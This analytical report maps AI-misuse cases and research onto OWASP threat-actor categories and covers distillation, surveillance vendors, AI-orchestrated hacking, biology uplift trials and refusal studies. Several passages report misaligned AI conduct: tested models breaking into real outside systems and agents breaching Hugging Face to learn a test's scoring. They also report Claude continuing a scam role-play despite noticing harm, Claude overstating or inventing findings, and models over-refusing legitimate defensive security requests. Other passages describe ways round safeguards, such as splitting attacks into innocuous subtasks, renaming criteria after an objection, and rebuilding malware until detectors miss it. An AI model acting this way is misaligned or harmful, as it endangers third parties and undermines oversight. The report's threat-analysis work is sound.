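Claude also had very little information about the scam. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing companion, and neither the payments nor the false advertising appeared in the conversations. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning did identify the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but Claude stayed in character. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese networks that resell access to Claude, so they were the kind that Anthropic's general checks for account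 abuse often disrupt. Those checks can work without anyone identifying a romance scam.

Knowing that the operation was a scam changed what Anthropic could do after the bans. It sent Apple and Google details of the apps' publishers and how the apps had evaded review, and it alerted the companies whose models had handled images and suggested replies. If Anthropic had banned the studio only for reselling access, it would not have sent those warnings, and the studio could have carried on with another model.

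### Corporations that copy a rival's model

OWASP defined its corporations category by information warfare and competitive intelligence, and both terms fit misuse of AI. Competitive intelligence is a reasonable name for copying a rival's model, and information warfare describes what companies that sell propaganda do.

Anthropic says that it disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies between February and August 2026. For five of them it published counts of exchanges, meaning a request to Claude and its reply:

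| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

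The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot hold only if both companies were active throughout the three months. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high, so ranking the companies by their totals would be misleading. None of the figures measures how much a company's own models improved as a result.

The companies mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model produces before it answers. Alibaba made Claude write out this working by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then trained its Qwen models on the text. Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Moonshot presented Claude's answers as Kimi's.

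The other two companies got hold of conversations less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts of people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the shell company's purpose was to collect the conversations for training.

In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is a standard technique, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate training method. Anthropic objects to covert copying on an industrial scale without permission, usually through fake accounts, stolen cards or stolen API keys. The officials' defence doesn't address those methods, or the forwarding of customers' private data to another company. But Anthropic competes with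 these companies and wrote the terms that forbid the copying. It also uses "illicit" for both apparent fraud and mere breaches of its own rules, which deserve different weights.

Here, labelling the misuser a corporation changes the provider's response. Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to a particular organisation so that it can act against them all together instead of banning them one at a time. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training another model. Summarising makes sense against a competitor but would do little to stop a fraudster, who has no use for the reasoning.

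Identifying the corporation behind an account still takes work, because a single account can serve several competing companies. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. Some of those accounts were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that assigned each account to one company would sometimes be wrong.

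### Companies that sell surveillance and propaganda

Other companies misuse models on behalf of clients. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributed the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools, or to someone acting for it. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and had it estimate each writer's location, political leanings and demographic group. The user also created more than 255 fake social media accounts, apparently for later use.

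In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T product from a leaked brochure, and Anthropic found that the user was building something that closely matched it. The brochure also described how such fake accounts could infiltrate private chat groups and lead to the hacking of people's devices. Anthropic caught the project at a pilot stage and found no sign of those later steps. Knowing the company was unusually helpful in this case because its sales material gave a good idea of where the work was heading.

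A surveillance supplier can be a single person. In Mali, someone who was probably an independent consultant in Bamako used Claude to build the state intelligence service a monitoring platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform could produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. Banning the consultant from Claude did not stop the surveillance, because the platform ran on the client's premises with a local model. "Corporation" describes one consultant poorly, but the arrangement between supplier and client is the same as with a large firm.

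LKM Company, a French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, sold influence rather than surveillance. The operation, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-54002, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for readers on six continents. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, often adding a political slant. The agency slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, and on 11 September 2025 its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

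Anthropic concluded that the agency changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. The 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo typically supported its government, but Anthropic could not identify the clients and found no evidence that any government was directing the work. So an analyst who studied the agency's own intentions would learn little except that it wanted to be paid. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers.

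Another company sold a similar service for elections. Anthropic linked BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Turkish technology company behind the operation in Malaysia, to a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and managed about a thousand fake accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The company was also seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

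These cases suggest why the corporate category works fairly well. A company often lasts longer than any of its accounts. It has a name, products and clients, and it usually has to advertise, so investigators can connect its accounts and reasonably guess what it will do next. A provider can also ban the whole company and warn others in the industry.

The corporate category is less useful for identifying who is responsible. OWASP describes corporations that attack for their own benefit, but a surveillance vendor or propaganda agency serves its clients' aims, and a client whose supplier is stopped can hire another. Misuse can also look much like ordinary commercial work. A marketer in Kenya used the same template to fake grassroots support for a government minister and to promote retail brands. A provider could not have distinguished the political deception from the advertising by the format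 of the requests.

### Are AI agents the new worms?

OWASP's category for non-target-specific agents consists of programs such as worms, unlike the other three, which consist of people. A worm infects whatever vulnerable machine it reaches, and it can keep spreading after its author loses interest. Defenders can't deter or arrest it, so they repair the weakness it exploits and remove the copies.

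People still make such programs, sometimes with AI. An Iranian user used Claude to help build surveillance software for Windows that could spread through USB drives. The program resembles OWASP's original examples, but its author has accounts that a provider can close, so classifying the author is more useful to the provider than classifying the program.

AI agents are better understood as tools than as a newer version of the worm, and a provider should classify whoever is using them. Like worms, they can work for hours without supervision and attack many targets at once. The affiliate who searched 1.8 million apps looked for victims as widely as a worm does, with no particular one in mind at the start. But in the hacking cases that Anthropic studied, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. An agent that runs on Claude also stops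 when Anthropic cuts off its access, unless the user has another model ready. Anthropic did not report an AI agent that copied itself from machine to machine in any of the September cases.

The case for treating an agent as the threat itself is stronger when nobody meant it to attack anyone. In 2026, models from several leading companies broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents with Claude. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

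These incidents happened while the companies were testing their own products, and no customer had asked for them, so they were not misuse in the sense of deliberate harm by a user. OWASP's definitions have no obvious place for the models either. Its form for describing threat agents allows for humans, acting deliberately or accidentally, and for natural events such as floods. Intel's 2015 paper is stricter and says that "threat agents are human". The testers' configuration mistake fits under "human, unintentional", but that category does not explain why the models acted as they did.

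A programmer can work out what a worm will attack by reading its code, so there is no need to ask what the worm intends. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and its developer can't list them in advance. For a defender, it may be enough to say that an agent intends an outcome if it changes its methods to reach it, trying another route when one is blocked and stopping once it has the result. This doesn't require the agent to be conscious or to wish anyone harm. By this standard, the tested models intended to complete the tasks they had been set.

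Identifying an AI agent's apparent goal can help testers choose precautions. In another incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. The evaluation group METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. If so, testers could reduce the danger by keeping the scoring method out of the agents' reach or by ensuring that knowing it gives them no advantage.

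It also exposes a problem with OWASP's formula. An analyst who took "intentions" to mean hostile intentions would score these models at zero, even though they had broken into real systems. The analyst would need to score the agent's goal and how much damage it would cause in pursuing it. Past activities may be easier to interpret for models than for people. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so one copy's behavior in a test is much better evidence of how another will behave in similar conditions than one employee's theft is of how a colleague will behave.

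Such an incident also calls for a different response, because the company has no customer to ban. It has to isolate its tests properly, watch what the agents do and change how it trains them. This is closer to how defenders deal with a worm than to how they deal with a criminal, though here the company made the agent and controls the machines it runs on.

### The four categories compared

| Category | Closest observed actors | Fit |
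|---|---|---|
| Employees | The OpenAI engineer, who denies the charge; North Korean workers in remote jobs; staff who misuse a model for their employer | Good for theft from the AI company itself. Poor for misuse, because the provider is seldom the employer and many of the staff are loyal |
| Organised crime and criminals | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates; the dating-app studio | "Criminal" helps to predict the next step. "Organised" describes the studio well and the affiliates only loosely |
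| Corporations | Seven Chinese AI companies; S2T; LKM Company; BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Good, because a company outlasts its accounts and a provider can act against all of them. Weaker where the aims belong to a client |
| Non-target specific | Malware that people built with AI; models that broke into outside systems during tests | Poor for misuse, where a person is behind the program. Partial for the tested models, which pursued goals that nobody meant as an attack |

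## Capabilities: what an actor's own skill predicts when the model supplies skill

OWASP's formula has one term, capabilities, for everything an actor can do. When the actor uses an AI model, that term combines the actor's own skill, the model's help, and the money, people and software that support both. A provider trying to predict harm has to separate these because they change at different speeds. Becoming a good hacker takes years, but a new model can make thousands of people more capable on the day it is released.

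Uplift, the usual name for the model's help, is how much more harm an actor can do with the model than without it, so it can't be measured from the harm alone. Suppose a veteran hacker and a beginner each steal a customer database with Claude's help. The veteran would have succeeded without Claude but taken a few days longer, whereas the beginner couldn't have started. The thefts do the same damage, but the uplift is much larger for the beginner.

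An actor's resources include money, accomplices, time and scaffolding, which is the code and tools built around a model so that it can carry out many steps on its own. Scaffolding is easy to mistake for skill because some actors write it themselves, which takes engineering ability, while others download it for free.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) splits capability further, into technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. It proposes that a developer should state which kind of person it is worried about before it tests a model. A good programmer who knows no microbiology and a microbiologist who can't program would get different profiles, though they could get the same score on OWASP's single term. All six attributes describe the actor.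 They exclude uplift, which is what the model adds, because the developer's tests are supposed to measure it.

### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein, is the largest study of skill among people who misuse a model. They summarised the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's goal, such as avoiding detection. The study recorded 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

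Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 used it to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It has three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
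| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of the actor's intent, technical sophistication, threat-intelligence signals, and tactics for evading detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is. The API and the coding agent Claude Code get the most points |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from automated safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences |

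"Vulnerability" here has little to do with a flaw in the victim's website. It refers mainly to what the model can contribute.

Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score. Cyber-risk scores traditionally multiply their parts, but then a zero on one part would make the whole score zero, even for a case worth investigating. One of their examples is an inexperienced user with no hostile intent who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Another is someone who has built working malware but hasn't yet attacked anybody. The drawback of adding is that the score measures only how concerning a case of AI misuse is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

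### What the correlations mean

Claude graded each actor's technical sophistication from the actor's prompts and use of tools. This grade is part of the risk score, so Guru and colleagues correlated it with the rest of the score to avoid partly comparing the grade with itself. The correlation was r = 0.28. The number of techniques an account used correlated with the risk score at r = 0.27.

Sophistication accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score, and breadth of techniques for about 7% of the variation in the score. These figures are squared correlation coefficients, which give the share of the variation that a straight-line estimate accounts for. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. At 1, an account's sophistication would be enough to work out the rest of its score exactly, and at 0, a straight-line estimate from sophistication would be no better than guessing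 the average.

If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the more sophisticated of two accounts picked at random from the 832 has the higher remaining score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With this many accounts, the link is very unlikely to be a fluke. Allowing only for chance, the true correlation is between about 0.22 and 0.34. But the link would be of little use for deciding which of two accounts to investigate first.

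Skill also made little difference to how many techniques people used. According to Anthropic's summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. An analyst who still took the use of 16 techniques as a sign of an experienced team would misjudge many beginners.

The study also found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, but the mix changed. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

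Guru and colleagues conclude that technical skill, number of techniques and choice of interface are weak predictors of how much uplift a model gives an actor. They say that orchestration, meaning how an actor gets a model to chain the steps of an attack, now separates low-risk from high-risk actors. The data support only the narrower conclusion that, among accounts Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, Claude's grade for skill is a weak predictor of the rest of Anthropic's score.

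### How the sample can shrink a correlation

The distance people run in training predicts their finishing time well among everyone who enters a city marathon, but poorly among the first twenty finishers, because all of them train hard. Training still matters just as much for those twenty, but we can't measure its effect by comparing people who barely differ in training, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

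The 832 accounts probably cover a restricted range of skill too. Guru and colleagues could include an account only if Anthropic had caught it and had enough detail to map its techniques. A beginner who asked for a virus, was refused and gave up would leave very little to map. An expert who split the work between several accounts, or did the incriminating parts on an open-weight model, might never have been caught.

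The size of the effect depends on how much of the spread is lost. If r is the correlation in the full population and u is the spread of skill in the sample divided by the spread in the full population, then the correlation in the sample is:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

The formula holds when accounts enter the sample according to skill alone and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. Suppose the true correlation among all hackers who try to misuse Claude is 0.5, and the sample has half their spread of skill. The formula then gives 0.25 divided by the square root of 0.8125, or 0.28, which is also the figure Guru and colleagues reported. This shows that a fairly strong link could look this weak, but not that the true correlation is 0.5, because nobody knows the real spread.

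Selection can also depend on the score. Anthropic is more likely to notice accounts that do skilled work or make alarming requests, so the sample tends to miss accounts with low skill and low risk, which weakens a positive correlation further. But if careful experts who ask Claude for only a little help tend to escape notice, the sample has too few skilled people with low scores, and its correlation is too high.

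The sample also contains no innocent customers, so it can't show which signals would help a provider with its main task, picking a few hackers out of a very large number of legitimate programmers. Skill might be poor at ranking banned accounts but still help distinguish them from everyone else's, or it might be useless for both.

### What the grades and the score measure

Claude could only grade what it saw, so it may have underrated an experienced intruder who typed short, lazy instructions or overrated a beginner who pasted in somebody else's code. After an hour of work, much of the text in a session is also Claude's own. The grade is therefore probably a better measure of how the person, model and scaffolding perform together than of what the person could do alone.

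Errors of this kind usually weaken a correlation. If half the variation in the grades were random noise, a correlation of 0.28 with the grades would correspond to about 0.40 with actual skill. The correlation could also be inflated, because the grade and the rest of the score come from the same recorded activity, and an account with a long, vivid record could get high marks on both.

A more basic problem is that ARiES measures how much AI enabled an account, and its impact part counts potential consequences as well as actual ones. An experienced hacker who breaks into a hospital with homemade tools and asks Claude one question about a database could do enormous damage and still get a modest score. For predicting harm, it would be more useful to compare actors' skill with what happened to their victims, such as the number of systems entered or the money lost.

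ARiES doesn't directly measure uplift, because there is no estimate of what each person would have done without Claude. If uplift were measured, it might correlate only weakly with skill, because beginners have the most to learn from a model while experts can make better use of it, and the two effects could largely cancel out. Skill could still be a good predictor of harm even if it were unrelated to uplift.

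Guru and colleagues removed the sophistication grade to test whether their ranking depended on it. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96. This shows that the ranking is robust, but it isn't strong evidence that skill is unimportant, because the grade is one of four factors that share the 35 threat points and dropping it removes only a small part of the total score.

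Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, since accounts get points for the harm their requests could enable and lateral movement is harmful. The marker is still useful to a provider, because someone who needs help with lateral movement has probably already got into a network, and there may be time to warn the victim.

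The rise in risk scores over the year has several possible causes. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A move to Claude Code, which 80% of the actors misused at some stage, would also raise scores because using it adds points. The shift from phishing towards work inside networks is better evidence that actors changed their behaviour, since it doesn't depend on how Anthropic awards points.

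### GTG-1002: ordinary techniques and a score of 100

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that it describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. In September 2025 Anthropic found the group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

The group got the maximum ARiES score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had used about as many and several low-risk accounts had used more. Ranking the accounts by number of techniques would therefore have missed the most serious case in the study.

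The group's tools were also ordinary. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that penetration testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group built its own scaffolding, which connected Claude to the tools, split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, gave the tasks to separate copies of Claude, and kept track of the results.

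Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operators also decided when to use stolen passwords and what data to take.

Guru and colleagues use the case to argue that orchestration matters more than technique. The case is good evidence that counting techniques doesn't work, but weaker evidence that an actor's own capabilities have stopped mattering. Anthropic also describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and found signs that it passed its access on to other teams, which a lone beginner would not have had. Known links to a state and successful break-ins at government agencies would also raise a group's score under "threat" and "impact", so it is unclear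 how much of the score of 100 is due to the scaffolding and how much to the group behind it.

The operators' judgement also mattered, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Somebody had to check these claims, and a person who couldn't tell a real password from an invented one would have wasted a lot of time. This advantage of skilled people is likely to shrink as models become more reliable.

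### GTG-10007: two undergraduates and a supply of exploits

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, which included two undergraduates in Changsha, ran a research programme that would once have required a team of specialists. Anyone who judged the group by its members' education would consider it a minor threat.

The programme looked for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. According to Anthropic, the group loaded the internal software of network appliances into a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something closer to source code. An AI agent made thousands of calls to the decompiler as it examined the result, and suggested where a flaw might be. The system, which kept running while its owners were away, then had exploit code written for the suspected flaw, tested it on a copy of the product in the group's own lab, and revised it until it worked.

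One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product that companies install to detect intruders. In separate operations, it stole student data from an education-technology company and got into a retailer's live systems.

The students are a doubtful example of the claim Anthropic makes about cases like theirs, that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The one who had interned at a security company probably knew a good deal about hacking before using Claude. Designing a system that finds flaws, tests them and records the results also takes skill. Without an estimate of what the group could have done by hand, we can't tell how much they relied on their own skill and how much on Claude. The case does show that being a student is a poor sign of low capability.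 That was true before AI, but it matters more when a small group can run so many attacks at once.

Anthropic's related claim, that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, has better support, because very different actors now use similar automation. In an espionage case that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, an established Russian state group, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A Russian-speaking extortionist used an open-source testing platform whose agents attacked web applications without supervision, and also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. An investigator who saw only the automation would have trouble telling the spies, the students and the extortionist apart.

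Scaffolding may not remain a good signal either. GTG-1002 had to build its own, but free frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of it. As more people download these frameworks, the presence of scaffolding becomes weaker evidence about the person using it. A provider can still see the activity it produces, such as many parallel sessions and requests that arrive faster than anyone can type. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of autonomous work. However, honest penetration testers also automate their work.

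### Biology: better answers on a screen

Hacking is a favourable case for uplift because a model with access to a computer can do the work, not just explain it. To make a biological weapon, somebody has to obtain materials, keep cells alive and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. The evidence so far suggests that models help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with lab work.

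For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading models from 2025, others had only the internet, and ten alternated between the two conditions from task to task.

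Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The improvement is large, but novices with models still got most of the answers wrong.

They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The comparison slightly favors them because the experts, who had no AI help, got only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a long virology task, the models gave no clear advantage. Everyone in that task had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding it was much of the help the models could have given.

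The models often did better alone than when novices used them, perhaps because some novices asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Skill at using a model is also a capability. It has little to do with knowing biology and is quicker to learn than biology. The models' safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

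### Biology: what happened in the laboratory

The largest public laboratory trial had a less dramatic result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers, and the rest could use the internet but not AI.

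Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't exclude a sizeable effect in either direction. The models did seem to help with intermediate steps. The clearest example was growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, though this could be chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

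*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts, weakens a common explanation for the trial's result. Many people thought the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing something by hand and is hard to put into words. If so, better models might not help them much. But in a cloning task the paper examined, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before they assembled anything. This step was computational, and the models often got it wrong.

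Hong and colleagues counted 56 participants with model access as having requested the correct materials. Twelve of them (21%) succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41%.

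The higher figure may overstate how well the people who chose wrongly would have done at the bench with good advice, because those who chose correctly were perhaps more careful in general. Still, some of what looked like missing manual skill was bad guidance from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the 2025 trial probably understates what novices could do now.

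No trial of comparable size has yet tested this with newer models. The AI company Reflection has begun laboratory trials, but the novice study in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) involved only planning. A small number of novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, which is a strong conclusion for a small sample with one extreme result. Comparing two models is also a better way to learn which helps more than to learn how much help either adds beyond a search engine.

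### Who still has an advantage

Specialists disagree about how long laboratory work will remain a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The low completion rates in the 2025 trial are some evidence against this, at least for novices who work alone and have only eight weeks.

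Machines may take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks that require software, one of OpenAI's smaller models wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments and operate the instruments, but Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built it, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its breakdowns. Automation could make what an actor can do depend on resources instead of skill, because somebody without such a laboratory would need the money to build one or permission to use one.

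*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that uplift may also depend on what the user already knows. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skills that novices lack, so a model that saves the biologist a month of work could add more danger than one that gets a novice halfway to the same goal. Trials that recruit only novices can't measure how much a model helps experts.

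A person's skill and equipment therefore seem to predict more in biology than in hacking, but a provider has trouble seeing them. It can read a question about growing cells without knowing whether the person has an incubator. The best clue may be a university address or a research company's customer account. Either one suggests that the person is more capable of causing harm, but also that they have an ordinary reason to ask. A provider that judged customers by capability alone would treat working scientists as the most dangerous.

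## Intentions: what can be read from a request

A virologist and a bioterrorist can ask a model the same question, and the important difference is what they mean to do with the answer. In OWASP's formula, this falls under "intentions", which combines three things. Motive is the reason for acting, such as money, politics or revenge. A stalker and a debt collector, for example, can want the same address for different reasons. The intended act is what the person plans to do, such as copying a customer database. Seriousness is how firmly they mean to go through with it. A teenager who asks how to rob a bank may have no plan to rob one.

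The intended act is usually easier to find in a conversation than the user's seriousness or motive, because users have to describe a task to get help with it. Seriousness can be judged from effort. According to Anthropic, the extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that was not yet public, which rules out idle curiosity. Motive is the hardest to see, because somebody who wants a database copied doesn't need to explain why. The reason may become clear only when the victim receives a ransom demand.

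### The evidence a provider has

Some users state their purpose. One user in China told Claude they were a defence intelligence writer in charge of a team of three, and asked for briefings on foreign microwave weapons for senior party, military or security officials. Much of the material was public, so without the stated job and readership the work might have looked like a journalist's.

The content of a request can also narrow down its purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives a series of example requests. The first is to check a private program for common security flaws, the next is to also write code that exploits any flaws, and the last is to find vulnerable targets online and attack them. The paper uses the series to show how much of an attack the model would be doing, but each addition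 also leaves fewer innocent explanations.

Sometimes only the sequence of requests is suspicious. The Moscow procurement manager who was evading trade controls asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". In the Central African radio operation, Claude objected that a scheme for scoring staff gave weight to their politics. The user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. An investigator who saw only the final version would take it for an ordinary personnel form, but the two versions together are good evidence of what the user wanted.

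A named target can also indicate intent, but the name may be wrong. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) points out that models commonly judge a hacking request by the web address in it, without checking which system is at that address. A tester who runs a practice site on their own machine under a famous address will therefore get a refusal. The paper proposes that AI agents inspect the target before they decide.

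Providers can't have people read every conversation, so they use classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag risky requests, and investigators follow up on some of the flags. Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider gets a million requests about computer security, of which 100 come from people planning an attack. A classifier that catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct.

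### What a stated purpose is worth

People who want forbidden help often claim a job or a permission that would make the request respectable. How much such a claim tells a provider depends on who else makes it:

Odds of hostility after the claim = odds before × (share of hostile users who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it)

If 30% of hostile users and 30% of honest users say they are authorised testers, the provider learns nothing from the claim. If 50% of hostile users say so but only 5% of honest ones do, the claim raises the odds of hostility tenfold. Even then, if only one user in a thousand is hostile, about 99 in every 100 people making the claim are honest.

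There is some evidence that models are more likely to refuse users who say their work is authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused prompts and compared the same set of tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

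These rates imply that fewer than 150 of the exchanges contained such a statement. The models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. Still, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a similar effect in four small open-weight models, which refused more often when a prompt began with a claim of authority that they couldn't verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, which is hard to explain if the models were reasoning about the claim itself.

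Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three refused one version and carried out the other. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), changing the stated goal from misleading people to improving a document lowered refusals only from 44.2% to 41%, a difference that could be chance, as the test used just 13 prompts. Asking whether the conduct was acceptable, instead of asking for help with it, raised refusals from 52% to 88%. The models in these studies don't seem to follow any consistent rule about stated purposes.

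An admission of bad intent is usually better evidence than a claim of good intent, because few people falsely say they are planning a crime. OpenAI's policy reflects this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) says that a model should refuse a user who clearly expresses an intent to harm, even if it would give the same information to somebody else. But relying on admissions mostly catches careless people. Anthropic remarks that open malice is often a sign of an actor who is "not all that sophisticated".

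### How accurately people and models judge intent

Even people who study a request closely often disagree about it. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) chose 1,275 prompts that were hard for an automated classifier to categorize. About 70% came from a set written to deceive safety systems. Annotators read each prompt without any other information, wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted, and judged whether the prompt was harmful.

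Annotators who judged the same prompts agreed on harmfulness with a Cohen's kappa (κ) of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the annotators had called half the prompts harmful, this would mean that they agreed on about 78% of them. Their verdicts matched the collection's original labels only 72% of the time. People would probably agree more often on everyday requests, but providers don't need help with those.

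Ferrao and colleagues also tested models on five other collections of prompts. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when a classifier catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.815 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.782. A much smaller model the researchers had trained to state the user's intent before giving a verdict averaged 0.836. GPT-5.4 and the smaller model both scored lower on a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 0.676 and 0.743.

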